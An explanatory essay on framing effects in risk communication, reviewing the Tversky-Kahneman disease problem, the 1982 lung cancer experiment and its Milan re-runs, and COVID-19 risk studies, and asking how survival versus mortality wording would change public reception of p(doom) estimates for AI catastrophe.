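# Chance of Survival or Chance of Death: How the Wording of a Catastrophe Probability Changes Its Reception

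## Background: two ways to state the same risk

A 90 percent chance of surviving an operation and a 10 percent chance of dying give the same information, because every patient either lives or dies. If 90 of every 100 patients survive, the other 10 die, and subtracting either number from 100 gives the other. Death is the complement of survival here, meaning that it happens whenever survival does not. The probability of an event's complement is one minus the probability of the event.

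People nonetheless respond differently to the two, and psychologists call the difference a framing effect. A frame is one of several wordings that describe the same fact. The survival frame states a risk as the chance that people live, or that a catastrophe does not happen, while the mortality frame states the same risk as the chance that people die, or that the catastrophe happens. The labels come from *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986), which used them for two versions of one medical question.

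Almost every theory of rational choice rules out framing effects. Tversky and Kahneman used the term invariance for the principle that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. They considered it so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it. People would satisfy invariance if they converted every risk into one standard form, such as the rate of survival, before thinking about it. They do something similar with ordinary sentences, often forgetting the exact words within moments, but they do not do it spontaneously with risks.

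### Judging one thing and choosing between two

Researchers long treated framing as a single phenomenon, which caused a good deal of confusion. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, sorted the experiments into distinct types, two of which matter for a stated risk. Attribute framing describes one feature of one thing positively or negatively, as in "90 percent survive" and "10 percent die". The listener only has to judge the thing. Risky-choice framing describes a choice between a sure option and a risky one, either in terms of gains or in terms of losses. (Their remaining type, goal framing, concerns persuasion: whether to stress the benefits of doing something or the costs of not doing it.)

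The standard example of risky-choice framing is the disease problem from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs to combat it. One group read about the programs in terms of lives saved, the other in terms of deaths.

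| Frame | Sure program | Chose it | Risky program | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 72% | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 28% |
| Mortality (155 people) | 400 people will die | 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 78% |

The two rows describe the same pair of programs. If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 people saves 200 on average. Yet support for the sure program fell from 72 percent to 22 percent when the wording changed. Each student saw only one version, so the evidence is the difference between the groups. Tversky and Kahneman reported seeing the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

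The result has held up in a much larger sample. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, gave the problem to 2,058 American adults as part of a long battery of surveys designed to test how well language models can imitate individual people. They kept the numbers but replaced the either-or choice with a six-point scale, from 1 (strongly favor the sure program) to 6 (strongly favor the risky one). The average answer was 2.85 in the survival frame and 3.84 in the mortality frame. When the same people answered the same version about three weeks later, the averages were 2.83 and 3.76. A gap of roughly one point is large on this scale, and chance cannot plausibly account for it. The effect is still less dramatic than the 1981 percentages might suggest, because the mortality group's average was only slightly on the gamble's side of the neutral point, 3.5.

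Heilman and Miclea list several studies that failed to reproduce the framing effect and several more that found a smaller one than in 1981. The wording of the disease problem may be part of the reason. The survival frame describes the sure program only by the 200 who live, and the mortality frame only by the 400 who die, but both frames give the good and the bad outcome of the risky program. For *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, published in *Psychological Science*, researchers wrote nine descriptions of the options for each frame and tested all 81 pairings on two samples, of 906 and 521 people. A considerable framing effect remained in this balanced design, but some of the classic result does come from comparing descriptions that leave out different halves of the outcome.

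Attribute framing and risky-choice framing can move people in opposite directions. In the disease problem, the survival frame made people more cautious, and they took the sure 200. But when the survival frame describes a single operation that is the more dangerous of two treatments in the short run, "90 percent survive" makes the operation look better, so more people accept its danger. This happened in the 1982 lung cancer experiment, where surgery was more popular in the survival frame than in the mortality frame although it carried an immediate risk of death. Positive wording can therefore make people more or less cautious, depending on whether it describes the results of each option or the merits of the risky one.

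A sentence such as "there is a 90 percent chance that humanity survives advanced AI" looks more like the description of the operation. If the analogy holds, the survival frame should make people more willing to go ahead with AI, and the mortality frame should make them less willing.

### Prospect theory in outline

Tversky and Kahneman explained their results with prospect theory, which describes how people actually evaluate risky options rather than how they should. According to the theory, people value changes from a reference point, the level against which an outcome feels better or worse, rather than final states such as the number of people alive next year. Wording can move the reference point. In *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior*, Giuliani, Cannito and colleagues (2022) explain that in the disease problem, the word "saved" sets the reference point at 600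 dead, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" sets it at nobody dead, so every death is a loss.

Each additional life, or death, counts for a little less than the one before. Tversky and Kahneman illustrated this with money. The difference between gaining $10 and gaining $20 feels bigger than the difference between gaining $110 and gaining $120, and the same is true of losses. Suppose, for illustration, that felt value grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 14.1 units. Saving 600 is worth about 24.5, so a one-third chance of saving them is worth about 8.2, and the sure program is more attractive. In the mortality frame, 400 certain deaths hurt by 20 units, while a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths hurts by about 16.3, so the gamble is less painful. If felt value grew in a straight line, the programs would tie in both frames, and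 the wording would not favor either one.

Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. People often use it to explain the disease problem, but it explains little of the result. If every death feels twice as bad, both programs in the mortality frame become twice as bad and their order stays the same. Loss aversion matters when a wording turns the same difference from a gain into a loss. In an example Tversky and Kahneman took from the economist Richard Thaler, American shops were going to charge different prices for cash and credit cards, and representatives of the card industry asked them to call the difference a cash discount rather than a credit-card surcharge. Customers mind paying a surcharge more than missing a discount of the same amount. By the same reasoning, 10 deaths in 100, seen as a loss from full safety, should weigh more than 90 survivors,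 seen as an incomplete gain.

Prospect theory also describes how people weigh probabilities. An option that yields outcome x with probability p and outcome y with probability q has the value w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y). Here v is the felt value of an outcome, and w is a decision weight, which is how much a probability counts in the person's evaluation. Small probabilities get more weight than they should, moderate and large ones get less, and the weights of an event and its complement add up to no more than one. Tversky and Kahneman inferred that people will pay more to cut a risk from 1 percent to zero than from 2 percent to 1 percent, though the reduction is equal.

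Overweighting only partly explains why "a 10 percent chance of death" sounds so alarming. If 10 percent counts as though it were 15 percent, then 90 percent can count for at most 85 percent, so the survival frame should sound too gloomy as well. The weights alone do not make survival wording more reassuring than mortality wording, so the shift in reference point must explain most of the difference.

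Other psychologists think the effect can be explained without reference points. Giuliani and colleagues describe several such accounts. In one, people compare how pleasant the words in the two options sound. In another, known as fuzzy-trace theory, they reduce the options to their gist. In the survival frame, one program saves some people and the other might save nobody, so they choose the first. In the mortality frame, some people die under one program and perhaps nobody dies under the other, so they choose the second. Both accounts predict the 1981 answers as well as prospect theory does, so the disease problem cannot settle which is right. The experiment with 81 pairings gives the rival accounts some support, since the tone or gist of the descriptions accounted for a substantial part of the differences in people's answers, which prospect theory does not predict. If the effect comes from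 how pleasant the words sound, it does not require a choice between two programs and could appear whenever someone states a number, including in a bare forecast.

Tversky and Kahneman warned in 1986 that the usual shape of the value function may not apply to ruinous losses. Human extinction is about as ruinous as a loss can be, and the experiments with modest sums of money do not show how people evaluate it.

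### From an operation to an AI forecast

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some people count only extinction, while others include a future in which humans survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. Some estimates cover the next decade and others the next century, and some assume that somebody builds AI more capable than humans. The name puts the number in the mortality frame, as did the public estimates of "more than 10 percent" that made news in September 2026. The probability of avoiding such a catastrophe has no common name.

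No experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to hear the probability of human extinction from AI as either a chance of survival or a chance of death. Any answer for AI is therefore an inference from cases such as surgery, and AI risks differ from surgical risks in ways that could weaken or strengthen the effect of the wording.

The surgeon's number summarizes the outcomes of patients who have already had the operation. We have no similar record of civilizations that built advanced AI, so an estimate of the risk from AI is a judgment based on arguments and partial evidence. Two informed people can give very different numbers without either misreading the data. A listener who is told "ten in a hundred" therefore has less to judge the number by, apart from its wording and the person who gave it.

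A patient also hears the risk because they have a decision to make. The students in the disease problem chose between two programs, so the researchers could measure the effect by counting choices. Someone who reads an AI estimate in the news usually has no choice to make, but the wording can still change how worried they are, whether they believe the speaker, or which policies they support. Attribute framing is therefore the closer model for most such statements. Legislators weighing a pause in AI development do face a choice, but it is unclear which option would count as the sure one, since pausing has risks of its own.

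"Survival" is also less specific for humanity than for a surgical patient. A patient who survives an operation is alive, with whatever complications follow, but humanity survives if even one person does not die. This includes a flourishing world, a world in which AI systems hold power and humans live on their terms, a permanent dictatorship, and a war that kills most people but not all. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent, "a 90 percent chance that humanity survives" is correct arithmetic, but a listener could easily take it for a 90 percent chance that things go well, which the person who gave the estimate may not believe.

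## The 1982 lung cancer experiment and its re-run in Milan

The best-known medical test of survival and mortality wording appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in May 1982. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), including Amos Tversky, asked people to imagine they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. The 1,153 participants were 238 outpatients with various chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians, so the researchers could compare physicians, who usually state medical risks, with people who hear them.

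Everyone chose between the same two sets of prospects. The researchers varied whether participants read about the chance of living or the chance of dying, and whether the treatments were identified as surgery and radiation or left unnamed. They also presented the numbers as either cumulative probabilities or life expectancy. Cumulative probabilities give the share of patients who have died, or who are still alive, at successive dates. Life expectancy gives the average number of years that patients live.

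These were the cumulative figures for every 100 patients:

| Date | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| One year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| Five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Participants in the survival frame read only the numbers alive, and participants in the mortality frame read only the numbers dead.

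Surgery kills 10 patients in 100 almost immediately, and after a year 9 more in 100 are alive with radiation than with surgery. By the fifth year, 12 more in 100 are alive with surgery. Psychologists usually call surgery the risky option because of the immediate danger, but radiation is risky too, since 78 patients in 100 die within five years. The experiment therefore combines risky-choice framing, because people choose between two options as in the disease problem, with attribute framing, because the wording describes how well each treatment works.

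In all three populations, surgery was substantially more popular in the survival frame than in the mortality frame. It was also more popular when the treatments were named, and when participants read life expectancies instead of cumulative probabilities. The effect of the names suggests that people relied partly on their existing opinions of surgery and radiation. Life expectancy may have helped surgery because an average over many years does not show the deaths in the first few weeks. McNeil and colleagues hoped that physicians and patients who knew about these effects would make less biased decisions.

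### Three pairs of percentages

Writers who cite the experiment give different figures for how many people chose surgery. The figures cover different groups of participants:

| Who the figures cover | Chose surgery, survival frame | Chose surgery, mortality frame | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Participants who read named treatments and cumulative figures (probable) | 82% | 56% | 26 points |
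| Physicians | 84% | 50% | 34 points |

Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, report that overall 75 percent of respondents chose surgery in the survival frame and 58 percent in the mortality frame. Woodhead (2006), in *Debiasing the framing effect in younger and older adults' medical decision making*, reports the same result as the share who chose radiation, which was 25 percent in the survival frame and 42 percent in the mortality frame.

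Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 account of the experiment reported that 18 and 44 percent chose radiation, which leaves 82 and 56 percent for surgery. Fewer than 600 people, about half of the sample, gave those answers, and the problem they printed has named treatments and cumulative figures, so their pair probably covers the half of the participants who knew which treatment was which. The overall pair seems to combine every version of the question. Named treatments made surgery more popular, so adding the people who read about unidentified treatments should have lowered the 56 percent. It is 58 percent in the overall pair, most likely because that pair includes the life-expectancy answers, which favored surgery.

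The figures of 84 and 50 percent come from Kahneman's retelling in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and cover only the physicians. If the physicians answered the version that Tversky and Kahneman printed, the wording shifted their choices by 34 points, compared with 26 for all participants. That fits the 1986 report that the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians, or among business students with training in statistics, than among clinic patients. However, quoting 84 and 50 percent as the result of the whole experiment makes the average effect look twice as large as it was.

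Retellings have introduced other changes. *Puzzle*, a teaser on Statistics.com, has surgeons as the respondents, who would have had professional reasons to favor surgery, although McNeil and colleagues' summary mentions only physicians. The teaser also reduces the information to one sentence, either that 90 percent survive the first month or that 10 percent die in it. The 1982 participants had to compare two treatments at three dates, and later research suggests that this extra information mattered a great deal.

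### Does a 10-point risk look bigger as deaths?

McNeil and colleagues thought that the immediate danger of surgery was its most noticeable drawback, and that the wording changed how large this drawback seemed. They argued that the difference between 0 and 10 deaths in the mortality frame feels larger than the difference between 100 and 90 survivors in the survival frame. Tversky and Kahneman repeated this explanation in 1986.

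The explanation sounds right, but it describes the result more than it accounts for it. Prospect theory offers two possible reasons why the step from 0 to 10 might feel larger: people might distort the two probabilities differently, or they might weigh deaths more heavily than survivors. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman estimated both tendencies from people's choices between money gambles. Their formula for the weight that a probability receives is

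w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where p is the stated probability and γ (gamma) sets how strongly people distort it. A γ of 1 would mean no distortion. They estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

In the survival frame, radiation offers certain survival to the end of treatment, which has a weight of 1. Surgery offers a 90 percent chance, which the formula weights at about 0.712, so the gap between the treatments is 0.288. In the mortality frame, radiation carries no chance of death by the end of treatment, which has a weight of 0. Surgery carries a 10 percent chance, which the formula weights at about 0.170, so the gap is only 0.170.

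People give full weight to a certain outcome and much less to one that is very likely, so a drop from 100 to 90 percent survival looks like a serious loss. This distortion of probabilities therefore makes surgery look more dangerous in the survival frame, which is the opposite of what McNeil and colleagues proposed.

Loss aversion reverses the order. The 1992 estimate was that a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size, which raises 0.170 to 0.383, above 0.288. Any multiplier above about 1.7 would also reverse the order. If 10 deaths do look like a bigger gap, the reason is that people feel deaths as losses, not that they misjudge a 10 percent probability.

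This does not yet explain why people changed their choice, because loss aversion also magnifies the later deaths. The same calculation for all three dates gives these gaps:

| Date | Gap in survival frame | Gap in mortality frame, before loss aversion | Gap in mortality frame, with loss aversion | Treatment ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | 0.288 | 0.170 | 0.383 | Radiation |
| One year | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.138 | Radiation |
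| Five years | 0.066 | 0.092 | 0.208 | Surgery |

The mortality frame makes the early danger of surgery seem larger, but it magnifies the later danger of radiation by a greater factor. If a person gave the three dates equal importance, radiation would lead by 0.284 in the survival frame and by 0.313 in the mortality frame, so framing would have almost no effect. Radiation would also be the favorite in both frames, whereas most of the 1982 participants preferred surgery.

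The paper's explanation can still work if people mostly ignore the later dates, or if they weigh the danger of the operation against something the wording doesn't change. A patient might believe that surgery removes a tumor for good while radiation only shrinks it. The danger of surgery would then outweigh that belief more easily when the patient thinks of the danger as 10 deaths. Participants chose surgery more often when they knew its name, which is some evidence that people held such beliefs.

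All of this is an illustration, because the parameters come from gambles over money and nobody has estimated them for a person's own death. It does show that the step from "10 looks bigger than 90 out of 100" to a change of treatment depends on assumptions that the experiment did not test. A much simpler explanation, that many people misread the numbers, also remains possible.

### The Milan experiments

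Laura Macchi and Edoardo Zulato, psychologists at the University of Milano-Bicocca, suspected that the list of deaths misled participants. In the mortality frame, participants read that among 100 surgery patients there are 10 deaths during treatment, 32 after one year and 66 after five. These are running totals, so the 32 include the first 10 and the 66 include the 32. Someone who reads quickly may take each number as new deaths and add them up, getting 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 deaths for surgery and 0 + 23 + 78 = 101 for radiation. Both totals are impossible for 100 patients, but they make radiation seem to save more lives over five years, when it actually saves fewer.

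Macchi and Zulato based this idea on the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners expect a speaker to say only what is new and relevant. If a doctor has already mentioned 10 deaths, a listener expects the next number to be about other deaths. The survival frame does not cause this confusion because the number of people still alive can only shrink, so a reader who sees 90, then 68, then 34 takes each number as the part of the previous group that remains. If Macchi and Zulato are right, readers understand different facts from the two frames even though both contain the same information.

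The Milan researchers first repeated the original experiment in Italian with 50 students of medicine, 50 of statistics and 50 from other departments. In the survival frame, 81.3 percent chose surgery, compared with 20.0 percent in the mortality frame. This 61-point gap is more than three times the overall gap in 1982. It appeared in all three groups and was largest among the statistics students, although their training should have made them used to cumulative figures.

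The researchers recorded what the students said while they decided. Most students in the mortality frame said something was wrong with the numbers. One worked out both totals and concluded that "if people are 100 cannot be that way", but chose radiation anyway because its total was lower.

In their second study, Macchi and Zulato rewrote the problem so that readers could add up the deaths. The new mortality frame for surgery listed 10 deaths during treatment, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years, for a total of 66. They also clarified the survival frame by writing that 68 "of these" 90 patients were alive after a year. They randomly gave 180 students either the old or the new figures, in one of the two frames. The old figures produced the usual gap between the frames. With the new figures, 73.3 percent chose surgery in the survival frame and 71.1 percent in the mortality frame.

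The third study was an online survey of 430 Italians with an average age of 29, who read only the mortality frame. One group saw the original running totals, and another saw the version with "more" deaths at each date. A third saw the deaths in each interval, such as 22 patients who "die in the interval between treatment and 1 year".

| Study | How the figures were given | Chose surgery, survival frame | Chose surgery, mortality frame |
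|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running totals | 81.3% | 20.0% |
| 2 | Running totals | 64.4% | 22.2% |
| 2 | Additional deaths | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| 3 | Running totals | No group | 17.0% |
| 3 | Additional deaths | No group | 68.5% |
| 3 | Deaths per interval | No group | 59.1% |

After choosing, participants in the third study judged whether the numbers in the problem were correct. When the problem gave running totals, 51.8 percent thought the numbers were wrong, usually because the deaths exceeded 100. Only 11.4 percent thought so when it gave additional deaths, and 10.7 percent when it gave deaths per interval. The difference suggests that roughly 40 percent of readers noticed a contradiction that came from their own reading of the text. Macchi and Zulato point out that others may have added up the numbers wrongly without noticing.

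Of the 117 people who chose radiation after reading running totals, 53 said, to explain their choice, that it was more effective in the long run. That is false, since radiation leaves 12 fewer patients alive after five years. Only about a quarter of those who chose radiation after reading one of the clearer versions gave this reason. Most said they wanted to avoid the danger of dying during treatment, which is a good reason to choose radiation. Some people may have made up their reasons afterward, which could distort these figures, but it is hard to see why they would make up this false one so much more often after reading running totals.

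### How much of the effect was misreading?

Macchi and Zulato concluded that the 1982 effect came mainly from badly worded statistics. Their results are strong evidence that misreading caused most of the effect in Milan. In the second study, the new figures raised support for surgery by about 49 points in the mortality frame, the one they expected people to misread, and by only 9 in the survival frame.

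The case is weaker for the original experiment, for several reasons. One is that only 45 students in the second study read each version with the new figures, so the margin of error around the 2-point gap is about 18 points in either direction. The study rules out an effect as large as those that Macchi and Zulato got from running totals, but not the overall gap of 17 points that McNeil and colleagues found in 1982.

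Besides changing how easy the numbers were to add, the new mortality frame made the later advantage of surgery more prominent. With running totals, the last comparison readers see is 66 deaths with surgery against 78 with radiation, a difference of 12. With additional deaths, it is 34 against 55, a difference of 21. The rewritten survival frame still ends on 34 survivors against 22. Some of the extra support for surgery could have come from this change of emphasis, which could have hidden a smaller effect of the words "die" and "survive".

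The participants were also different. The first two studies used only students, and the online sample was young and four-fifths female. None of the studies included practicing physicians, who made up a large part of the 1982 sample and read cumulative survival figures as part of their work. Perhaps half of a group of Italian students would add up running totals, but experienced doctors seem less likely to do so, and the wording affected them at least as much as it affected patients. Nobody asked the 1982 participants whether they understood the numbers, so the share who misread them is unknown. In the mortality frame, 42 percent of them chose radiation, compared with about 80 percent in Milan. Misreading may have been less common in the original experiment because of its language or its participants.

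The third study showed that clearer figures lead more people to choose surgery when they read about deaths. It had no survival frame, so it could not show whether people who read the same clear figures about survivors would choose surgery even more often. Macchi and Zulato acknowledged this limitation for the version that gave deaths per interval.

### Other experiments with clearer figures

Several American experiments partly fill this gap because they gave people figures for deaths or survivors per interval in both frames. If the framing effect occurs only because people add up running totals, it should disappear in all of these versions.

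The evidence is mixed. In her 1987 master's thesis at the University of Massachusetts, Tengs gave the lung cancer problem to undergraduates. According to Macchi and Zulato's summary, she ran one experiment with 123 people in which the treatments were not named, and another with 68 people in which they were. She found a framing effect with running totals but none with deaths per interval. With deaths per interval, 62 percent chose surgery in the mortality frame, close to the 59.1 percent in Milan.

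Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008), in *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, reached a different result. They gave 102 undergraduates three versions of the problem, which presented outcomes as running totals, figures per interval or life expectancy. The comparison group showed a framing effect in two of the three versions, including the one with figures per interval. This group had only 54 students, so the finding is fragile. Woodhead describes a 2004 study by Mashat with the same procedure, in which the effect appeared only with running totals.

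In Woodhead's own experiment, younger adults showed a framing effect with both running totals and figures per interval. Older adults showed it only with figures per interval, where there is nothing to add up incorrectly. Stoner (2007), in *The effects of framing on decision making*, tested 108 people over 60, who decided either alone or with another person. Those who decided together showed the effect with both running totals and figures per interval, while those who decided alone showed it only with life expectancy.

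Figures per interval produced a framing effect in four of these groups but not in three. Small samples probably explain some of the disagreement, and no single result is strong evidence. Taken together, the results still count against the view that misreading is the only cause. If the effect came entirely from adding up running totals, it should not appear repeatedly in versions without them, and certainly not with life expectancy, which contains no series of deaths.

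Almashat and colleagues and Woodhead also tested a remedy, asking some participants to list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. The framing effect disappeared among the undergraduates in the 2008 study and among Woodhead's younger adults, but not among her older adults. The exercise need not have worked by making people recheck numbers they had misread. Miller and Fagley had already removed the framing effect in 1991 by asking people for a reason before they chose between programs like those in the disease problem, where there are no running totals to misread. Writing down reasons seems to help people look past the wording even when they have understood the numbers correctly, though Levin and Chapman found in 1990 that asking for a justification left the effect in place.

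Woodhead noticed that older adults who had received or given care, or who knew someone with cancer, were less likely to show the framing effect. They could draw on that experience as well as the wording.

### Real patients

All of these experiments asked people to imagine a diagnosis. Siminoff and Fetting (1989), in *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, studied how 100 patients with breast cancer and their physicians actually decided on additional treatment. They expected patients to choose more aggressive treatment when the physician described the outcomes negatively. They found no significant association between the wording and either the treatment patients chose or whether they followed the physician's recommendation.

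This is a reason to doubt that a single phrase decides many real treatments. It is weaker evidence against framing effects in general, because the researchers did not assign the wording at random, and the physicians tended to describe outcomes in similar ways, which makes differences between frames hard to detect. The patients also had a recommendation from a physician they knew, which is far more guidance than a page of numbers. Even so, a physician's recommendation did not eliminate the framing effect in a 2001 experiment by McKee, which Woodhead describes. The younger and older adults in that experiment preferred surgery in the survival frame and radiation in the mortality frame.

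The 1982 problem is a poor guide to how people react to one number, because it combines six numbers for two treatments in a form that many readers misunderstood. Someone who hears only that 10 percent of patients die, or only that 90 percent survive, has no series of deaths to add up and no other treatment to compare. Most public estimates of p(doom) are single percentages like these. If misreading were the whole cause of the lung cancer result, people should react the same way to a 10 percent chance of death and a 90 percent chance of survival when each is stated alone.

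## A single risk with no rival option: treatments and COVID-19

Researchers have tested that prediction many times. One of the tests closest to a bare forecast took place in the summer of 2020, when a University of Cambridge group studied how an online calculator should tell people their risk of dying if they caught COVID-19. The group surveyed 5,520 people in the United Kingdom in four rounds (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021, *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*).

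### Two percent die, 98 percent survive

The last round had 2,500 participants, who matched the country's population in age and sex. Each saw one of five mock-ups of a calculator's result, at a risk level of 0.01, 0.1, 2 or 20 percent. Two of the mock-ups, seen by 891 people in all, differed only in framing. Both showed the result on a visual scale without other risks for comparison, but one gave the share of people with this result who would die of COVID-19 and the other gave the share who would survive (2 percent and 98 percent, at the 2 percent risk level).

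Participants said how likely death seemed, how worried they would be and how certain the result looked, much as someone might react to a forecast in the news. They did not have to choose a treatment.

Freeman and colleagues had planned five comparisons between mock-ups, each on several measures. None of the differences was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. However, they had designed the survey to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and the observed differences between the two wordings were smaller than that. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group, which lets researchers compare results from different scales.

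The evidence that wording changes perceived risk is weak. People who read about survival rated death as less likely than people who read a text-only mock-up about deaths, averaging 2.55 and 2.90 respectively on a seven-point scale. But the text-only version also listed risks for other age groups and had no visual scale, so the wording may not explain the gap. Freeman and colleagues reported no significant difference in perceived likelihood between the two matching mock-ups.

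They also found no reliable difference between the mock-ups when they asked people directly how worried the result would make them. The wording seemed to matter more when the questions were about particular activities, such as shopping in a busy supermarket or eating in a restaurant. On a seven-point scale, worry averaged 4.61 in the survival frame and 4.89 in the mortality frame, a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations that was significant only before correction for multiple tests.

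Switching the wording from survival to death raised worry by only 0.28 points, but the size of the risk had little effect either. People who saw a 20 percent risk of death averaged 5.23 on the same questions, and people who saw a 0.01 percent risk averaged 4.52. Multiplying the risk by 2,000 therefore raised worry by 0.71 points, about two and a half times as much as the change in wording did. Worry about supermarkets also depends on things the calculator did not cover, such as the danger of infecting someone else, which may be why neither change had much effect.

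The mortality frame also made the estimate look less certain. On a scale from 1 (very certain) to 7 (very uncertain), people who read about deaths rated the result 3.32 on average, and people who read about survival rated it 3.09. The effect size was again 0.18. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about deaths would give the higher rating about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the wording made no difference. Freeman and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

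One possible explanation is that the mock-ups showed a range around each estimate. The range for the 2 percent risk was 1 to 3 percent, so in the mortality frame the top is three times the bottom. In the survival frame, the same range is 97 to 99 percent, which looks very precise. Estimates of p(doom) often have much wider ranges, so the same thing could happen to them. A 5 to 20 percent chance of death sounds very uncertain, while an 80 to 95 percent chance of survival sounds fairly settled.

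People also seemed to understand the survival frame less well. Freeman and colleagues asked participants how many of 10,000 people with the same result would die or, in the survival frame, how many would survive. Although participants could see the answer, the odds of a correct response were half as high in the survival frame, according to an exploratory analysis. Freeman and colleagues suggest that people were less used to hearing about survival rates than about COVID-19 deaths, which governments and the media reported every day. Public discussion of AI risk has a similar imbalance, since the familiar number is the chance of doom.

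In an earlier round, some participants read that a 30-year-old man with no health conditions had a 20 percent risk of dying, and that an 85-year-old man with two conditions had a 0.1 percent risk. They still rated the older man's risk as higher, evidently because they judged the figures against what they already believed about COVID-19. Many people have equally firm beliefs about AI, and a p(doom) estimate that contradicts those beliefs may have little effect in either wording.

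### Rating one treatment

Experiments on treatments have often found larger effects. In *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2013) gave each of 500 male undergraduates one of five medical problems in one of two wordings, so about 50 students answered each version. In one problem, students rated a medicine after reading either that 70 of 100 patients got better or that 30 of 100 did not. This is a simple case of attribute framing, with one number and no second treatment.

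| Problem | Scale from 1 to 6 | Average, first wording | Average, second wording | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a medicine (70 improved, or 30 did not) | Very bad to very good | 4.36 | 3.26 | 0.64 |
| Follow advice to give up bacon (benefit of stopping, or harm of continuing) | Surely stop to surely continue | 2.56 | 2.10 | 0.40 |
| Choose a rescue program for 600 patients (saved, or die) | Sure program to gamble | 2.94 | 3.84 | 0.52 |
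| Choose a cancer treatment (alive, or dead) | Radiation to surgery | 3.22 | 2.68 | 0.42 |
| Choose between two eye surgeons (which complication is counted by its absence) | Doctor A to Doctor B | 2.18 | 4.14 | 1.21 |

The medicine's rating fell by more than a point, from fairly good to slightly below the middle of the scale. An effect size of 0.64 means that, about two times in three, a random student who read about the 70 would rate the medicine higher than one who read about the 30. Answers also varied much more with the negative wording. Some students may have worked out that 70 patients had improved while others reacted to the 30, though the averages alone are not enough to confirm this.

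The cancer problem bears on the dispute about the lung cancer experiment. Its negative wording stated that 50 of 100 surgery patients die because of the operation and 10 of the 50 survivors die within five years, while 80 of 100 radiation patients die within five years, so readers could not add the figures for either treatment up to more than 100 deaths. The framing effect still appeared, although it was only just significant with about 50 students per group.

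The largest effect came from the eye surgeons, where neither version was positive or negative overall. Of Doctor A's 200 patients, 9 had lost some sight and 3 had developed keratitis, an inflammation of the cornea. For Doctor B the numbers were 2 and 10. Students favored Doctor A when they read how many patients had kept their sight (191 for A, 198 for B) and how many had keratitis (3 and 10). They favored Doctor B when they read how many did not have keratitis (197 and 190) and how many had lost some sight (9 and 2). The difference between 3 and 10 looked larger than the difference between 190 and 197, so the students cared about whichever complication they saw in small numbers.

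Researchers in Geneva asked 1,431 doctors and 1,121 recently hospitalized patients to compare a new drug with an old one, using the results of an imaginary trial. The new drug raised survival from 94 to 96 percent, which means it cut deaths from 6 to 4 percent, but it caused more side effects. The researchers randomly assigned people to read either one description of this result or all of them together.

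| Description of the result | Doctors who rated the new drug more effective | Patients who did |
|---|---|---|
| Survival: 96% against 94% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Deaths: 4% against 6% | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Deaths fell by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All three | 69.8% | 71.2% |

The mortality frame made a treatment look better, because a drop from six deaths to four looked like a bigger improvement than a rise from 94 survivors to 96. People who saw every description answered almost the same way as people who saw only deaths. If full information is the standard, the survival frame was therefore the misleading one for this question, and a speaker cannot assume that the more reassuring wording is more balanced.

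In another survey, 63.7 percent of physicians recommended removing a patient's healthy second breast as a precaution when the question described an increase in mortality, but only 45.8 percent did when it described an equal decrease in survival.

The same logic should apply to AI policy. Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of catastrophe from 6 to 4 percent. An advocate could say it removes a third of the risk, and an opponent could say it raises our chance of survival from 94 to 96 percent. Both would be right, but the Geneva results suggest the first description would win far more support.

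### From perception to behavior

So far, most of the evidence concerns how people rate a number. Changing what they do is harder. The largest recent attempt to separate effects on ratings from effects on behavior is the Making Numbers Meaningful project, which reviewed research published through 2020 on presenting health statistics to the public. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) covered experiments in which people read about one probability at a time. They graded the credibility of 466 findings from 161 articles. Only a small share of the findings concerned framing. The table leaves out findings they considered too weak to use.

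| What researchers measured | Findings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How likely a bad event seems | 8 | Higher in 4 when people read the chance that it happens; no difference in 4 |
| How likely a good event seems | 11 | Higher in all 11 when people read the chance that it happens |
| Feelings about a bad event, such as worry | 2 | No difference |
| Intention to choose a treatment, benefits framed | 3 | Stronger in 2 with positive wording; no difference in 1 |
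| Intention to choose a treatment, harms framed | 4 | Weaker in all 4 with negative wording |
| Behavior | 1 | Followed the positive wording, by people's own report |
| Trust in the information | 1 | No difference |

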